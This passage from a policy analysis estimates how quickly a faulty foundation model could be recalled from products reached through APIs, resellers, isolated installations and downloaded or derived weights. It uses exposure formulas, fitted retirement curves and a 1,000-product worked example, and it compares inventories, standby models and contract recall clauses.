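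The firm and the hospitals could agree that a recall doesn't count as an outage. To prevent abuse, the firm should have to describe the fault in writing, tell the hospitals the date it learned of the fault, and get outside confirmation within a few days. The exception should not cover ordinary retirements, or a provider could call a model unsafe whenever it wanted to save money. The contract should also define the service as drafted letters, without promising a particular model. Similarly, a bank could require its supplier to continue the service on a different model during DORA's transition period.

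Government customers may resist any clause that lets a provider stop a model. Federal Times reported that the D.C. Circuit's majority, in the September ruling, took seriously the prospect of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits on how its product works. Keeping an off switch for safety reasons might therefore lose a provider the contract.

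For these customers, and for hospitals that route ambulances, the contract could let the customer decide whether to shut the model off. The provider would have to report a fault within hours, and the customer would have to decide by a fixed time whether to stop using the model, and record its reasons. This could leave a faulty model in use somewhat longer, but only the customer knows whether its dispatchers are ready to take over.

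## How long a recall would take

Broken cryptographic algorithms stayed in use for years, which suggests that a faulty foundation model would too. That prediction depends on four premises:

1. Dependencies are hidden, so owners don't know what they have to change.
2. Replacement is costly, so owners put it off.
3. Old versions keep working, so a product that never changes doesn't break.
4. Nobody can force the change.

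All four were true of MD5 in RADIUS. For an AI model, they depend on how the model reached the product:

| Delivery route | Dependencies are hidden | Replacement is costly | Old versions keep working | Nobody can force the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's API | Partly true | True | False | False |
| Cloud reseller | Mostly true | True | False | False, though two companies may have to act |
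| Isolated installation | Partly true | True, and the new model may need security approval | True | False inside the customer's own organisation |
| Downloaded weights | Mostly true | True | True | Mostly true |
| Derived model | True | True, and the developer may have to repeat the training | True, unless the provider hosts it | Mostly true |

The third and fourth premises fail for hosted models because the provider controls the model. Kim contrasts model retirements with deprecations in software libraries, where the old function usually keeps working for at least one more release. Earlier research found that Java programmers largely ignored deprecation warnings and never updated most of their uses of deprecated functions. They could do this because their programs still ran. When a provider shuts down a model, every request to it fails.

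In an isolated installation, the old model keeps working and the provider can't stop it. The customer's managers can order the model's removal, but it is less clear how far a government's order extends beyond the government's own systems. When the dispute began, Anthropic argued that a designation under Section 3252 could cover only the use of Claude in military contracts, not a contractor's work for other customers. An appeals court later upheld the designation under the other law, FASCSA. A group of former officials then warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent.

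For downloaded and derived models, all four premises are at least mostly true. The models that Nguyen and colleagues traced had public security warnings, yet thousands of projects still referred to them. Of the 24 models derived from the flagged sentiment classifier, only four had moved to a safe file format. The warnings had clearly not been enough, though a count at one moment can't show how quickly developers were responding.

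The second premise is a bigger obstacle for models than for cryptography, because two models never behave identically. In 7.5% of the changes Kim collected, the developer mentioned changing the settings sent with each request, sometimes because the new model didn't accept the old ones. Kim also cites research in which prompts lost much of their accuracy when moved to another model unless someone adapted them, and a study in which the new model got individual questions wrong that didn't show up in overall test scores. Verint's old prompt transferred well, so the amount of work varies. But the developer of a hosted product has to do this work after the old model has gone, and the product is down in the meantime.

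### A formula for exposure

Let *wᵢ* be the share of products that use route *i*, *dᵢ* the share of those products that people can find, and *Fᵢ*(*t*) the share of the found products that have stopped using the faulty model by time *t* after the decision to recall it. The share of all products still exposed is

*E*(*t*) = Σ *wᵢ*[1 − *dᵢFᵢ*(*t*)].

For example, suppose 10% of products use downloaded weights, searchers can find half of them, and 40% of those found have stopped using the model after a month. Then 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 8% of all products are still exposed through downloaded weights.

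When a provider shuts down a model, *dᵢ* is 1, because nobody has to find a product to stop its requests. On the other routes, *Fᵢ*(*t*) is at most 1, so exposure never falls below Σ *wᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*). This floor is the exposure from products that nobody finds, and faster replacement can't lower it.

Outage needs a separate formula. If *Gᵢ*(*t*) is the share of the found products that have a working replacement, the share of all products in outage is

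*O*(*t*) = Σ *wᵢdᵢ*[*Fᵢ*(*t*) − *Gᵢ*(*t*)].

If every owner keeps the old model until the new one is ready, *F* equals *G* and there is no outage.

Both formulas count an idle product the same as a busy one. They also assume that a product never returns to the faulty model after leaving it, which is doubtful because Log4j kept reappearing.

### Fitting a curve to model retirements

Kim's retirement data give a rough value for *G* on the hosted routes. Of the changes that came after a shutdown, 55% came within three months. If developers make them at a constant rate *λ*, then

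1 − *e*^(−90*λ*) = 0.55,

so *λ* is about 0.0089 a day, and half of the changes come within about 78 days. That curve is too low at the start:

| Time since shutdown | Observed | Constant rate | Slowing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| One month | 27% | 23% | 27% |
| Three months | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| One year | – | 96% | 92% |

Developers fixed projects faster at first than the constant rate predicts, then slowed down. In the first week they fixed about 1.3% of the remaining projects each day. The daily rate fell to about 1.0% for the rest of the month and 0.8% for the next two months. This would happen if attentive owners acted first, leaving a growing proportion of inattentive ones.

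The last column of the table uses a curve that allows for this,

*F*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−(*t*/118)^0.84),

with *t* in days. It matches all three observations, although a curve with two adjustable numbers should come close to three points. After a year it leaves 8% of the projects unfixed, about twice as many as the constant rate does. Both figures for one year are extrapolations.

The true share of products left unfixed is probably even larger. Kim could see only projects that eventually changed, so both curves assume that every owner eventually acts. If 10% never act, the slowing curve leaves about 17% of products unfixed after a year.

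Anthropic's retirements, mostly with about 60 days' notice, most closely resemble a recall. The median change for its models came 72 days after the shutdown, even counting the developers who acted early. Kim's two coders found a reported breakdown in 63% of the late changes for Anthropic's models, compared with 19% for OpenAI's. This suggests that many of the late changes after short notice were repairs to code still in use, not just tidying of unused code.

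The curve is a less certain guide to how quickly people would stop using downloaded weights. Kim's developers had a broken product to fix, while a downloaded copy keeps working, so its holder might act more slowly. But a warning about wrong doses is a stronger reason to act than an ordinary retirement. Owners of popular websites patched Heartbleed with a half-life of two days or less, which shows how much urgency can speed up an easy fix.

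### An example with 1,000 products

Suppose 1,000 products use a faulty model. Almost all the inputs below are assumptions, since no published count of products by route seems to exist.

| Input | Hosted | Isolated | Downloaded or derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of products (invented) | 850 | 50 | 100 |
| Share that people can find | 100%, because no search is needed | 90% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
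| Time for half of the found products to stop | All stop within a day (assumed from past shutdowns) | 60 days (assumed, with the Pentagon as a rough check) | 78 days (assumed to match the retirement data) |
| Time for half to have a replacement | 78 days (from the retirement data) | 60 days (assumed) | 78 days (assumed) |

The example uses constant rates. It also assumes that owners of isolated, downloaded and derived models keep the old one until a replacement is ready, so all the outage is among hosted products. The results, rounded to whole products, are:

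| Time since the decision | Hosted, exposed | Isolated, exposed | Downloaded or derived, exposed | Total exposed | In outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0 | 49 | 100 | 149 | 842 |
| Three months | 0 | 21 | 72 | 93 | 382 |
| One year | 0 | 6 | 52 | 58 | 33 |

The provider removes the model from 85% of the products on the first day. After a year, 52 of the 58 exposed products use downloaded or derived models, and nobody has found 50 of those.

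Exposure also depends on how long each product keeps running the model. If the hosted shutdown takes four hours and 38 minutes, as it did for Fable 5, the 850 hosted products accumulate 164 product-days of exposure, while the other 150 accumulate about 29,300 over the year. But hosted products may be much busier. If each handled 100 times as many requests as one of the others, the hosted products would account for over a third of all the requests that the faulty model answered. A fast shutdown is therefore still worth having, even though the other 150 products account for most of the product-days.

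The outage figures are probably too high for commercial products, because many of the projects in the retirement data were experiments or abandoned. If half of the hosted products had a replacement within two weeks, 809 would be in outage after one day and 10 after three months. But recalling all of a provider's models could take longer than a retirement, because programmers might lose both the usual successor model and their coding tools. An AI coding assistant was listed as a co-author on 43% of the changes Kim matched to official retirements.

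Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most for exposure:

| Changed assumption | Exposed after one day | After three months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | 93 | 58 |
| 300 downloaded or derived products and 650 hosted | 348 | 238 | 162 |
| Searchers find 20% of downloaded or derived products | 149 | 110 | 86 |
| Searchers find 80% of them | 149 | 77 | 29 |
| Half of the found ones stop within 14 days | 147 | 71 | 56 |
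| Half of the found ones stop within a year | 149 | 113 | 81 |
| Half of the found isolated products stop within 10 days | 147 | 78 | 57 |
| Half of the found isolated products stop within 180 days | 149 | 109 | 68 |
| Resellers keep serving 250 hosted products for three days | 399 | 93 | 58 |

The number of downloaded and derived products is the input that makes the most difference, and it has the least evidence behind it. Cutting the half-life of these products from 78 days to 14 reduces exposure at three months, but at one year only two fewer products are exposed, because most of those still exposed by then are ones nobody found.

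### The Pentagon as one data point

The Pentagon is the only large user of an isolated model whose progress has been publicly estimated. Vincent reported Emil Michael's estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, 195 days after Defense Secretary Hegseth's order. If the remaining work shrank by a constant percentage each day until then, its half-life was 59 days, close to the 60 days in the example.

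The work probably didn't move at a constant rate, although one data point can't show whether it did. At a constant rate, about 70% of the work would have moved by 8 June, when the Pentagon was still testing replacements on classified systems. It seems more likely that the work moved slowly at first and faster later, but Michael's claim that Maven had moved "months ago" makes even this uncertain. If the work did start slowly, the example's figure of 21 exposed isolated products after three months is too low.

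When the dispute began, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported a forecast that removal would take at least three months. Operators would have to rearrange the data they fed into the models, rework how they shared it with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements worked as expected.

The Pentagon's experience is still a poor guide to how long an emergency recall would take, because the Pentagon had access to Claude while replacing it. Anthropic had promised to keep its models available for as long as the transition required.

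The percentage of work moved to another model also doesn't show whether people can do that work as well as before. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, did not let staff build agents or connect the models to their email. GenAI.mil is separate from the classified systems in Michael's estimate, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well those systems worked.

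### Estimates for each route

The ranges below are judgements based on these cases and calculations. They give the share of products on each route that would still be using the model after an urgent recall without special preparation. The last column gives the estimated chance that all three ranges in the row are right.

| Delivery route | Still exposed after one day | After three months | After one year | Confidence |
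|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's API | 0–5% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 90% |
| Cloud reseller | 0–50% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 80% |
| Isolated installation | 30–100% | 5–75% | 0–30% | 65% |
| Downloaded weights | 90–100% | 45–95% | 25–90% | 65% |
| Derived model | 95–100% | 60–98% | 40–95% | 55% |

The API estimate has the best evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both removed widely used models within about a day of deciding to. The range allows for a provider that keeps the model running for a few customers whose products could endanger people if the products stopped working. The range for resellers is wider because they have to act on the provider's decision, and some might wait for their own lawyers or engineers.

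For isolated installations, the length of a recall depends almost entirely on whether the customer will accept an outage. The Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude almost at once, while the Pentagon took seven months. A government department with a working alternative could complete a recall in a week.

The last two routes have wide ranges because nobody has tested an urgent recall on them. The figures are higher for derived models than for exact copies because derived models are harder to find and their owners may first want to know whether the models inherited the fault. A fault that affected only one file format could spread much less widely than one in the weights.

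Replacement is harder to predict than removal. It would probably take between three days and three months for half of the commercial products on the hosted routes to have a working replacement (about 70% confidence). The lower end assumes that the products are simple and that the same provider has a sound successor model. A product that sets doses would probably take longer, because testing matters more for it.

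### Why notice can't help

In Kim's data, long notice is the factor most clearly linked to timely migration, but an emergency recall gives almost no notice. Kim estimated the effect of notice from retirements announced at least 60 days ahead, so the estimate can't be used to predict exactly how much an hour's warning, like the one before Fable 5's shutdown, would help. But few owners could choose and test a new model in an hour.

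A provider could give product owners some notice by delaying the shutdown. In the example, a week's delay would keep the faulty model in up to 850 hosted products. If their owners worked at the pace of Kim's late changes, about 9% of them, or 77 products, would have a replacement by the end of the week. The delay would also shorten the outage for the other owners, but by no more than a week. A delay might be worthwhile for a minor fault that checks can catch, but it would be hard to justify for a model that changes doses.

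The alternative is to prepare before anyone knows of a fault, rather than during the notice period, by recording where each model is used, testing a standby model and agreeing on who must act.

### Comparing an inventory, a standby and recall clauses

Suppose each measure has the following effects in the example. The sizes are all assumptions:

- An inventory finds 60% of the isolated, downloaded and derived products that searchers would otherwise miss.
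- A tested standby lets 60% of hosted products switch within a day. It also halves the time that the found products on other routes need.
- Recall clauses find 20% of the products that searchers would otherwise miss, because each company has to pass the notice on. They also halve the time for removal and replacement on every route except the hosted shutdown itself, which already takes less than a day.

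The effects of combined measures multiply. For example, with an inventory, a recall misses 20 downloaded and derived products instead of 50, and adding clauses reduces that to 16.

| Measures in place | Exposed after one day | After three months | After one year | In outage after one day | After three months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | 93 | 58 | 842 | 382 | 33 |
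| Inventory | 149 | 75 | 26 | 842 | 382 | 33 |
| Tested standby | 148 | 71 | 55 | 337 | 153 | 13 |
| Recall clauses | 148 | 62 | 44 | 835 | 172 | 1 |
| All three | 145 | 22 | 18 | 334 | 69 | 1 |

The inventory reduces exposure after a year more than any other measure. This doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, because most of the exposure by then is in products that nobody has found. The result would change only if contract clauses helped find as many missing products as the inventory did, which seems unlikely because someone with free weights may have no contract with anyone.

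A standby model reduces first-day outages the most, because it is the only measure that puts a replacement in place before the shutdown. Its benefit depends on how many products have one. If only 20% of hosted products could switch within a day, 674 would still be down at the end of that day. If the fault also affected the standby models, the benefit could disappear.

There is also little evidence that a standby would work as well as assumed. Kim concludes that a company's claim to support several providers is not evidence of resilience, so the assumption applies only to firms that have rehearsed the switch.

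The ranking of the clauses is the least certain, because nobody has measured how much a contractual deadline speeds up a model's removal. Assuming that it halves the time is cautious, since such a clause might require faster removal. If every company that got the notice stopped using the model within 24 hours, 44 products would be exposed after a day, compared with 149 without any measures. But up to 106 more products would be down, and some might be in hospitals or control rooms that need the old model until staff can take over.

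An automatic check could remove some of the remaining delay with little effort. Kim suggests one that compares the model names in a program's code with the providers' retirement lists and stops developers from releasing a new version that uses a retired model. The same check could also use a list of recalled models. It would catch a forgotten project the next time somebody updated it, but a product that nobody updates would keep running the recalled model.
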